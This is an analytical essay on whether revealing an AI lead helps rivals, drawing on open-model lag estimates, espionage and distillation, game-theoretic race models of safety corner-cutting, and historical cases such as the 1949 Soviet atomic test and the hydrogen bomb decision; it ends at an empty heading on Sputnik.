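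Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. The lag tends to be longer on narrower tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking and related skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in the same field. FutureSearch cites an eight-month estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro from CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre.

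Company restrictions on access may not be why hacking skills spread more slowly. Epoch AI also found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, a skill nobody restricts.

These figures cannot show how much of the catching up comes from copying. We would expect a four-month lag if Chinese developers trained each model on the answers of the latest American models, but also if they were good engineers with fewer chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from "several months", by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic, which has an interest in both policies, did not estimate what stopping distillation alone would achieve. It also noted that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed, so the lag of open models may overstate how far behind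 China is.

### Staff and spies

Engineers who change jobs take with them the practical knowledge that papers omit. Rethink Priorities estimated that a developer with about $10 million for computing could have built a model like GPT-3 with only about four people who had two years' combined experience of training large models. Some of the people who made GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Recruiters may learn from an impressive announcement which team to approach, but people in a small industry often know that already.

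A thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without training it. Whether the theft is worth attempting depends partly on how good the model is. If an attempt costs 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, it makes sense only if the model is worth more than 50 to the thief. News of a large lead can raise the thief's estimate of the model's value above 50 and show which company to steal from.

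The evidence that disclosure prompts theft is weak. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it did not seem to have played a part in the spread of language models by 2022. Successful thefts can stay secret, however, as the existence of one Soviet spy at Los Alamos did for 70 years. In testimony to a U.S. House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood warned of ordinary espionage and distillation against American laboratories, and called such methods "inherently escalatory". Neither source shows that an announcement prompted a theft.

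The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a test of disclosure without access, because Anthropic described the model publicly but gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's essay quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". So a description alone can alarm people in a rival state. But one analyst's remark does not show that China then tried harder to steal the model, and Anthropic chose to quote it while arguing for tighter controls on China.

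Defenders of disclosure reply that a serious intelligence service would discover a large lead anyway. China's leaders knew they were behind before the Mythos announcement. A year before it, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in AI, according to Chhabra's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

The reply is less convincing about particular unreleased models. A spy who knows that the Americans are ahead in general may still not know which laboratory has just made a breakthrough, or in what. Even the American government has no insight into Safe Superintelligence. Most competing companies have no intelligence service and may first learn of a new capability from a public announcement. A project therefore gains little by keeping its scores secret if it worries mainly about a well-informed state, but it may gain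 some time over other companies if its staff don't talk.

Withholding the scores of a model already on sale does little to stop rivals from distilling or stealing it. A developer has to protect its networks to guard against theft. To guard against distillation, it has to control who can query the model and what answers they get. The American agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive.

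### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the leader. In *The Weapon of Openness*, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), who had run a large industrial laboratory, argued that secrecy does more harm than good over a long peacetime rivalry. He took the title from Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz accepted that publishing technical information strengthens adversaries, but thought it strengthens the open society more.

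Kantrowitz's reasoning starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. New ideas often come from outsiders, and a secret project has few. Errors are hard to correct when they are "cherished" by powerful people whose money or reputation depends on them. In open science a critic can attack such an error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, which the critic usually loses. Scientists who cannot publish have to seek the favour of their superiors, and access to secrets becomes a source of status. Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do the most damage in projects that attempt a large advance, because these involve the most mistakes.

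He argued that the Manhattan Project was not a counterexample because corruption takes time to spread, so a new organisation staffed by people with the habits of open science can work well in secret for a few years. He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a long-established system of secrecy.

Kantrowitz cited cryptography as evidence. The National Security Agency, a huge and secretive organisation, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might alert other countries that their codes were insecure. He concluded that the agency itself expected a small open effort to find things that other countries' best secret efforts would miss.

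The same field supplies a counterexample. The agency seems to have known of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. It is also not obvious that secret organisations decay as Kantrowitz predicted, since some have done technical work for decades without clearly getting worse. If the harm from secrecy stays constant rather than growing, a leader might reasonably accept it, especially in a contest that lasts only a few years. Private companies also routinely develop successful products in secret. Kantrowitz could answer that the market corrects companies' mistakes, but an AI company that kept its best models for internal use would lose much of that correction.

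Rivals can read published criticism too. If outsiders find a flaw in the leader's training method, everyone who uses the method can fix it. Openness then widens the lead only if the leader gains more than its rivals do, perhaps because its own managers become more honest or better people want to work there. Kantrowitz asserted that the open side gains more, but he did not measure the difference. He admitted that researchers like himself are biased towards openness.

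Kantrowitz's argument applies mainly to technical information, because critics need to see a method before they can find the mistake in it. A company that announces a score but keeps its method secret gets little of this help from critics. For missile defence, Kantrowitz proposed a different division, in which the government would keep its decoy designs secret but pay for open research on the science behind them.

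## Revealing how far apart the competitors are

A company that compares its scores with the leader's and learns it is far behind may give up or work harder. One that learns it is almost level may skip a safety test to get ahead. Economists and political scientists have modelled how hard competitors choose to work and how careful they choose to be, and news of a gap can affect these choices differently.

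### How hard a rival tries

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies innovation contests such as the Netflix Prize, which rewarded a team for improving the company's algorithm by 10%. In the paper's model, two competitors must each complete two stages, and nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. Each sees only its own progress unless the organiser announces that someone has finished the first stage.

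Such an announcement encourages the other competitor by showing that the stage can be reached, but also discourages it by showing that someone is ahead. Early in a contest, when people mostly doubt that the goal can be reached, the encouragement is stronger. Later, when everyone believes it can be, the competitor that is behind learns only that its chances have worsened.

Whether the laggard then quits depends on the size of the prize. Suppose research costs each competitor $1 million a month, the first stage takes six months on average and the second takes twelve. Ignoring interest, a leader that has finished the first stage should carry on if the prize is at least $12 million, the expected cost of the second stage. The laggard should carry on only if the prize is at least $24 million, since it still has to finish the first stage and may lose anyway. News of the leader's progress would therefore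 make the laggard quit if the prize were $20 million, but not if it were $30 million. The leading AI developers' spending suggests they expect a prize far above their costs, so news of a modest lead is unlikely to make them quit, though it might make a start-up quit.

In this model, a contest organiser, who wants as much effort as possible, does best by staying silent for set periods between announcements. A leader that wants less competition has the opposite aim, so it would keep a breakthrough secret if it came early, while rivals still doubt the goal can be reached, and announce it if it came late.

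Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, modelled when a firm would announce a breakthrough to its rival. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and a firm can prove that it has made the first without revealing how. Both already know that the goal is attainable. A rival still working on its first breakthrough responds to the announcement by cutting its effort, but one that has already made it works harder because it now knows that the firms are level. Announcing also has the drawback that the rival will never reveal its own progress afterwards.

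A firm therefore announces only if it expects its competitor to stay behind for a long time, so the research must be hard. In Kocourek's calculations, the firm announces at once if the project's value to a firm without competitors, after subtracting research costs, is less than about 26% of the patent's value. It never announces if that figure is above about 35%. In between, it sometimes announces and sometimes waits for the other firm to announce.

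According to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Kováč establishes when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing. Ding also cites work by Shao and co-authors on milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms in that work disclose when the deterrent effect is stronger. Gill (2008) found that a leader sometimes discloses interim results to show its commitment to a project and so induce a rival to leave, even though the rival learns something useful from them.

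In Ding's model, which concerns safety warnings, a lead encourages a rival to try to close it if the rival can still catch up, and deters the rival if not. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so few large developers have reason to regard a competitor's lead as insurmountable.

### A race in which care costs speed

A rival that works harder is not necessarily more dangerous, so a second group of models is about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses how many precautions to take, though precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and if it has been careless, its system may cause a disaster that harms everyone.

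"Racing to the Precipice" (2016) concludes that information tends to make the race more dangerous. The danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If the teams are bitter enemies, the danger is highest when all their capabilities are known to everyone.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the model by adding luck. Two states compete. Each has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance *k* is *x* − *s*, so a state that gives up 0.2 of safety gains 0.2 of performance. If it wins, it succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

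A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A safe victory by the other side is worth 1 − η, where η (eta) is the *enmity*. At η = 0 a state does not mind who wins, and at η = 1 it regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. Writing *P* for the state's chance of winning and *s*′ for its rival's safety, its expected payoff is:

payoff = *s* × *P* + (1 − η) × *s*′ × (1 − *P*)

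The chance of winning depends on the two performances, *k* and *k*′, and on the *decisiveness* of the race, *m*:

*P* = e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mk*′))

At *m* = 0, chance alone decides the winner. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

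Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, which they call private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the third, called public information, each state knows both capabilities.

### When the better performer always wins

The effect of information is easiest to work out when there is no luck. Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by some gap. The laggard can let the leader win, which gives it a payoff of (1 − η) times the leader's safety. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than the gap, for a payoff of roughly the leader's safety minus the gap. These payoffs are equal when the leader's safety equals the gap divided by η. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would overtake, so the leader chooses that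 level, or full safety if the gap is larger than η.

For example, with η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is one third and the chance of a disaster is two thirds. With a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

When capabilities are private, a state can base its safety, *s*, only on its own capability, *x*. Suppose every state sets its safety at a fixed fraction *a* of its capability, so that performances range from 0 to (1 − *a*)μ. If a state gives up a small amount of safety, ε, it overtakes a further ε/((1 − *a*)μ) of the rivals it might face. Those rivals have about the same safety as it does, so winning instead of losing is worth η*s*. But the state is also less safe in the cases it would have won anyway, which have probability *x*/μ. These effects balance when *a* = 1/(η + 1), so a state's safety is *x*/(η + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak states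 take the most risk because they expect to lose otherwise.

The overall risk is the winner's chance of causing a disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the two states might have. For μ of at least η + 1, the averages are:

public: η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

private: (η + 1)²/(3μ²)

With η = 0.9 and μ = 3, the risk is 27% when capabilities are public and about 13% when they are private. Public information is dangerous when the two states are within 0.9 of each other, which has a 51% chance. Because the stronger state wins, private information is dangerous only if both states are below 1.9, which has a 40% chance. The average risk in these dangerous cases is also lower when information is private, at a third compared with just over half.

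The order depends on the settings, however, even without luck.

| Enmity (η) | Range of capabilities (μ) | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0% | 25% | 19% |

In the last row, the two states dislike each other much less, and public information is the safer of the two realistic conditions. When μ is at least η + 1, public information is more dangerous than private information if μ exceeds ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η). Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first square as a cube, which seems to be a misprint. In the middle row, μ is below η + 1, so the risk under private information comes from a different formula, 1 − 2μ/(3(η + 1)).

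A wide, visible gap is safe in this model because the leader is careful and wins. The laggard's safety is 1 − η times the leader's, so at η = 0.9 a state that knows it is hopelessly behind chooses a safety of only 0.1. This does no harm as long as the laggard has no chance of winning.

### When luck matters

Luck makes a close race much less dangerous when capabilities are public, because with enough luck a small advantage is not worth the risk. If two states are equally capable and both know it, each has a 50% chance of winning, and sacrificing a little safety raises that chance by *m*/4 times the amount sacrificed. Weighing this gain against the added risk of disaster, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, the chance of disaster in an even race is 78% at *m* = 10, 56% at *m* = 5 and zero at *m* = 2. Without luck, the slightest advantage decides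 an even race, so each state keeps undercutting the other's safety until none is left.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that states' behaviour responds more slowly to luck when information is private. A state that cannot see its rival already has to average over all the rivals it might face, so a little luck hardly changes its calculation. Weak states keep cutting corners, and luck now lets some of them beat stronger and safer rivals. In their plotted example (η = 0.9, μ = 1.44), public information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6, and less dangerous below it. In a forum summary of the paper, they put the point strongly: "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive."

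This reversal is the main theoretical support for openness about capabilities, but it seems to rest on an error in the private-information formula. The formula calculates each state's chance of winning from the difference in capability, as though both had chosen the same level of safety. In fact, stronger states choose more safety, so the states' performances differ less than their capabilities. Luck therefore affects who wins more than the formula allows, and this reduces the temptation to cut corners on safety under private information too.

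Solving the same example numerically, but with the chances of winning based on performance, gives a risk at *m* = 6 of roughly 33% when capabilities are private and 44% when they are public. At *m* = 3, the risks are about 12% and 18%. The order does not reverse in either case. One reason is that a distant laggard now has some chance of winning and, at *m* = 6, does best with a safety of about 0.27, since its rival's success is worth so little to it.

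If *m* is below 1/η, or about 1.1 in this example, no state gains by cutting corners, so the risk is zero whether capabilities are private or public. Disclosing capabilities therefore has little effect on safety in a race decided largely by luck.

*Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and colleagues, uses a different kind of model, in which firms receive separate hints about whether a risky project is worthwhile and compete to invest first. Policies promoting disclosure by every firm may backfire in this model, again especially when competition is severe.

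### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their model with four cases, sorted by whether capabilities were public and how far the laggard was behind a capable leader. The entries describe the risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South African nuclear programme: low | Missile race of the 1950s: high |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

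South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The paper argues that secrecy avoided a race, because rivals did not know how far behind they were. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see that the nuclear powers are far ahead, and they accept limits in exchange for civilian technology. The other two cases are the American reactions to Sputnik, a public feat, and to Soviet missile claims that nobody could check.

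The table shows that the model can describe history, but it is weak evidence that the model is right. The cases were chosen after the model was built, there is only one in each cell, and some would fit in other cells. South Africa was not close behind the superpowers in any ordinary sense, and they hardly needed to race against a country with six bombs. The missile case depended on a Soviet bluff, whereas the states in the model cannot lie. The treaty has other explanations too, including alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the model, a state far behind is careful only when enmity is low, so the size of the gap alone would not explain why Brazil or Argentina held back.

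The table also leaves out decisiveness, on which the paper's main result depends. The paper examines it through the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were confident that a bomb would work. Spending rose steeply, and the project later went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the idea that people take more risks as a race becomes more decisive. But the United States was also at war by then, which raised enmity, and calculations had made Teller's fear look improbable before the test. Publishing less also doesn't necessarily mean taking less care, since Szilard was pressing for secrecy in 1939, when the uncertainty was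 greatest.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. The unsafe choice carried a growing private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Neither the planned comparison between those groups nor the participants' taste for risk showed the expected effect. The researchers instead attributed unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. This supports the assumption that people cut corners when they think they are losing. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk, so it cannot show whether hiding the score would have made anyone more careful.

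### What the models leave out

In both safety models, each state's capability is fixed before the race begins, so disclosure cannot help a laggard catch up through imitation or theft. A laggard that sees a wide gap also cannot sabotage or attack the leader. A large visible lead is therefore reassuring in these models, even where a government might see it as a reason to strike.

These models also assume that public information is perfectly accurate and covers both sides. A real leader usually discloses only its own position, and it may exaggerate or hold something back. After such a disclosure, the rival knows both capabilities while the leader knows only its own, and none of the three conditions covers this case. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states may choose what to share or may spy on one another, and suggest modelling this in future work.

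Their version has only two sides, while Armstrong and colleagues allowed for more. With five teams instead of two, and the same η = 0.9 and μ = 3, the risk rises from 27% to 51% when capabilities are public and from 13% to 46% when they are private. Secrecy is still safer, but by much less, because each team expects to face at least one strong competitor. Teams in the model cannot form alliances or merge, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging to reduce the danger.

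The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk of disaster depend on the loser's safety as well, it rose in all three conditions, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This matters for AI because a company in second place still trains and sells powerful systems.

Finally, nobody in these models can respond to what happens during the race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that when a race takes place all at once, the question of who can observe whom over time does not arise. In its own model, firms that face a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. The two safety models therefore cannot include the pacing benefit that Fudenberg and Koh found in visible progress.

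### How decisive is the race in 2026?

Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when developers are confident about how effort turns into progress, as when a new technology is a version of an old one, and low in a new field where much depends on finding an idea that works. In 2023 they warned that hype about human-level AI could needlessly increase the danger, since experts thought it was decades away. That judgement has held up poorly. Developers have known since GPT-3 that scale brings fairly predictable gains, and in 2026 AI systems settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' test, the race has become more decisive.

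Even when progress is predictable, a small lead may not be worth much. Its value depends on what the competitors are trying to win. In the market for AI models, a lead of a few weeks does not seem to give a company much of an advantage for long. Several companies have comparable models, and the one in second place can still earn a great deal. Decisiveness and enmity both look fairly low in that race, so disclosing a score should have little effect on how careful the competitors are.

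The contest could become one for lasting dominance if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. An early lead could then grow instead of shrinking, and a small advantage might settle the outcome. Governments that expected this would also have more to lose from a rival's success than companies do. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed makes such a contest more plausible, but it does not show that the company's lead was growing, since competitors may have sped up as well.

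AI Impacts argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because rushing may be a mistake even for a selfish competitor. A developer who believed this would value safety highly regardless of the scores. But competitors in the models act on their beliefs, so a laboratory or government that wrongly thinks a small lead will be decisive will still cut corners.

The effect of revealing a gap also depends on how much time carelessness saves. If skipping a safety test saves a month, a company two weeks behind can take the lead by skipping it, but a company four months behind cannot. News of the gap is therefore more likely to make the leading American companies cut corners on safety to compete with one another than to make developers of open models do so.

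## The Soviet atomic test of 1949: secret progress discovered

The Soviet Union kept its first atomic test secret, but American aircraft detected it and President Truman announced it. Everyone already knew that an atomic bomb would work, so the news was that the Soviet Union had one years before American intelligence had thought likely. The safety models treat a rival's capability as either known or unknown, but in 1949 the American government had a mistaken estimate of it.

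### Detection and announcement

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. According to Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, this was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Further flights, rainwater samples and British measurements confirmed that the dust came from a bomb. The system had been working routinely only since that spring, and Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), thinks the test might have remained secret without it.

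On 23 September Truman announced, in a statement reproduced by the Truman Library, that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". He did not give its date or say how it was detected, and he added that other nations were bound to develop atomic energy eventually.

Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders. They did not know that the United States could detect a test, and they had wanted secrecy to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work. Their news agency, Tass, replied two days later without admitting to a test. It suggested that foreigners might have noticed blasting for dams, mines and canals, and it exaggerated how long the Soviet Union had had the bomb, claiming that the country had possessed its secret since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* reported that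 officials in Washington doubted this claim because they thought their instruments would have picked up any earlier explosion, although the detection system barely existed in 1947.

### What American intelligence had expected

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the American estimates. In October 1946 analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr found the 1953 date again in a paper of 20 September, when the air force already had the debris. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

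The analysts had relied on old geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts recognised that this pointed to a large programme, but still concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply it. Steury also thinks they made too little allowance for espionage, captured German scientists and the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

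Most American atomic scientists had predicted the timing more accurately, estimating in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or never heard it.

The American government was calm in public. The Greymouth Evening Star's *U.S. Steps Up Production of Atom Bombs* (1949) reported that Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the news should surprise no one, and that atomic officials doubted it would lead to a major reorganisation of their programme. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, said American plans had always assumed another nation would build the bomb, but by mid-October he was campaigning for a crash programme to build a much bigger one.

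### The hydrogen bomb decision

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light elements fuse, and physicists thought it could be a thousand or more times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. Americans had worked on the theory for seven years without giving it much priority. On 5 October 1949, twelve days after Truman's announcement, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked his colleagues for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

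The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight present wanted an unconditional promise not to develop it. They wrote that humanity would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and that its atomic bombs would let it retaliate if anyone used a hydrogen bomb.

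McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. By 19 January 1950, a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had largely persuaded Truman to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January he met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

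The test gave new urgency to the hydrogen bomb, an existing idea that had been neglected, and Truman probably would not have decided to pursue it that winter otherwise. Some of the urgency came from losing the atomic monopoly, which would have happened whenever the Soviet Union succeeded, but the surprise added to it. Holloway notes that supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that a country that had tested an atomic bomb so early might well be ahead on the next weapon too. The Americans had no information about Soviet hydrogen bomb work, and after misjudging the date of the atomic test by almost four years, they had little reason to trust a reassuring guess.

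Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying only four days before Truman's decision, and Bundy and Holloway both think the confession came too late to affect it. The confession may have affected the pace of work afterwards, since supporters of the bomb cited it as a reason to hurry, and in March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. News reports in January had also hurried the decision, because Truman wanted to make it before a public debate began.

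American secrecy also narrowed the choice. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had. Bundy argues that Fermi and Rabi's suggestion could have become a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. Nobody proposed such a ban to Truman. Bundy blames this partly on secrecy, but more on Truman and Acheson's distrust of the Soviet Union. He does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban.

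### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could safely have followed Oppenheimer's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway, and asked what would have happened if the Americans had started a crash programme only after August 1953, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. York distinguished that bomb from a true "superbomb", in which a small atomic explosion sets off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

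| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have reached the superbomb within months of each other. That gap would have mattered little, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States could build weapons faster. It would also have had a large stockpile of atomic bombs and a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which was probably more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

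York thought the Soviet superbomb would probably have come later without an American one to show that a better design existed. Soviet records largely support this view, although the American test that prompted the Soviet breakthrough was in March 1954, not 1952 as he supposed. Holloway reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the 1952 test. Goncharov, who worked at the Soviet weapons laboratory from the 1950s, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that they found their method within two months of the 1954 test.

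Holloway's work is sometimes taken as a reason to doubt that American restraint would have achieved anything, because it shows that the Soviet programme was already under way. Goncharov recounts in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that in June 1948, after receiving material from Fuchs, the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. That autumn the physicist Andrei Sakharov conceived the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. So Truman's announcement did not start the Soviet programme, but it led Stalin to speed it up. In an earlier *Research note* (winter 1979–80), Holloway had found that Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus, but he wrote before the Soviet records came out.

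This evidence counts against the hope that the Soviet Union would have followed an American example, but it does not refute York, who never relied on that hope. Bundy's objection is more serious. He found York's argument persuasive "technically, but not politically", because a president who had held back alone would have suffered terribly at home if the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough. York also knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which Truman did not know when he made his decision.

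### Bomb production and NSC-68

The expansion of atomic bomb production owed less to the Soviet test. In a letter of July 1949, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Truman had already asked a committee to review a "proposed sharp acceleration" of the programme. He approved the expansion in October, after the test, which strengthened the case for a plan the armed forces already had and may have hastened its approval. The American test series of 1951 was also only partly a response to the Soviet test. An experiment that used a little fusion fuel to boost an atomic bomb was already on the schedule, and the scientists added another, on fusion itself, in response to the Soviet test.

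NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, called for a huge increase in military spending to counter the Soviet Union. It resulted indirectly from the hydrogen bomb decision. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed the bomb, had wanted a general review of military and diplomatic policy, hoping it would delay any immediate action. Acheson agreed to the review but not the delay, and the review produced NSC-68.

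Burr calls the Soviet test one of several stimuli for NSC-68, along with the Communist victory in China. But Truman still wanted to hold spending down, as Air Force Magazine (2000) notes, and he sent NSC-68 back to his advisers to find out what it would cost. He and Congress more than tripled the defence budget only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The test may also have contributed to the invasion. Burr cites the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov's view that Stalin approved North Korea's plan partly because he had become more confident of Communist strength, and Burr thinks the bomb emboldened Stalin.

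### Talk of preventive war

Some Americans had proposed attacking Soviet atomic plants well before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. After September 1949, people who thought war was inevitable could argue for fighting it early, because the Soviet Union had very few bombs but would have more every year.

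NSC-68 rejected a preventive attack, partly on the grounds that it would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that most Americans would find it repugnant. The best-known public calls for preventive war came a few months later. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later a newspaper quoted General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, as saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, the air force suspended Anderson, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

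Both men spoke during the first summer of the Korean War, when American troops were struggling to hold a corner of the peninsula. The war is probably why such talk became public then. But Anderson was talking about atomic sites because of the Soviet test, which also made waiting look dangerous to people who thought as he did.

### If Moscow had said more

Soviet secrecy postponed much of the American acceleration but did not prevent it. For four years Soviet scientists worked while American analysts assured their government that it had time. When the secret came out, the surprise made the American reaction stronger, but by then the Soviet Union had a working bomb.

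Revealing Soviet progress step by step might have calmed Washington. The argument that the Soviet Union might be ahead on the hydrogen bomb would certainly have been weaker if American analysts had seen the atomic bomb coming. But a statement alone would not have convinced them that it was. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. Newspapers gave his claim enormous headlines, but Time magazine pointed out that knowing the basic principles was not the same as having the technology to build a bomb. The following month, analysts pushed back the official estimate, writing that a Soviet bomb before 1953 was doubtful. Moscow would have had to show evidence, such as its reactors or its uranium.

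That evidence would have been useful to anyone trying to stop the programme. The United States and Britain were already buying up foreign uranium and restricting exports of equipment that could help produce it. They would have learned from an honest Soviet account which shipments to block and, in a war, which plants to bomb. An attack in 1948 was still unlikely. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs that summer, and Truman rejected preventive war even after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Stalin could not count on that, though, and he had good reason to expect that early news would make the Americans start their hydrogen bomb sooner.

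Soviet candour after September 1949 might have done more to calm Washington. In October the American air force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr says the estimate had little to do with the facts, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Publishing the true number would have corrected the estimate, but it would also have shown officers like Anderson how few bombs they had to destroy.

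## Sputnik and the missile gap: a public feat and a hidden arsenal

Eight years after hiding its first atomic test, the Soviet Union was eager to publicise its rockets. On 4 October 1957 it put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. This was a real achievement, and radio operators around the world could pick up the satellite's signal. Over the next few years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted about how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) his factories were making, but the missile force hardly existed, and no outsider could count the missiles. People often treat Sputnik and the missile boasts as a single shock, partly because the same type of rocket carried the satellite and served as the missile.

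### What Washington knew about Sputnik

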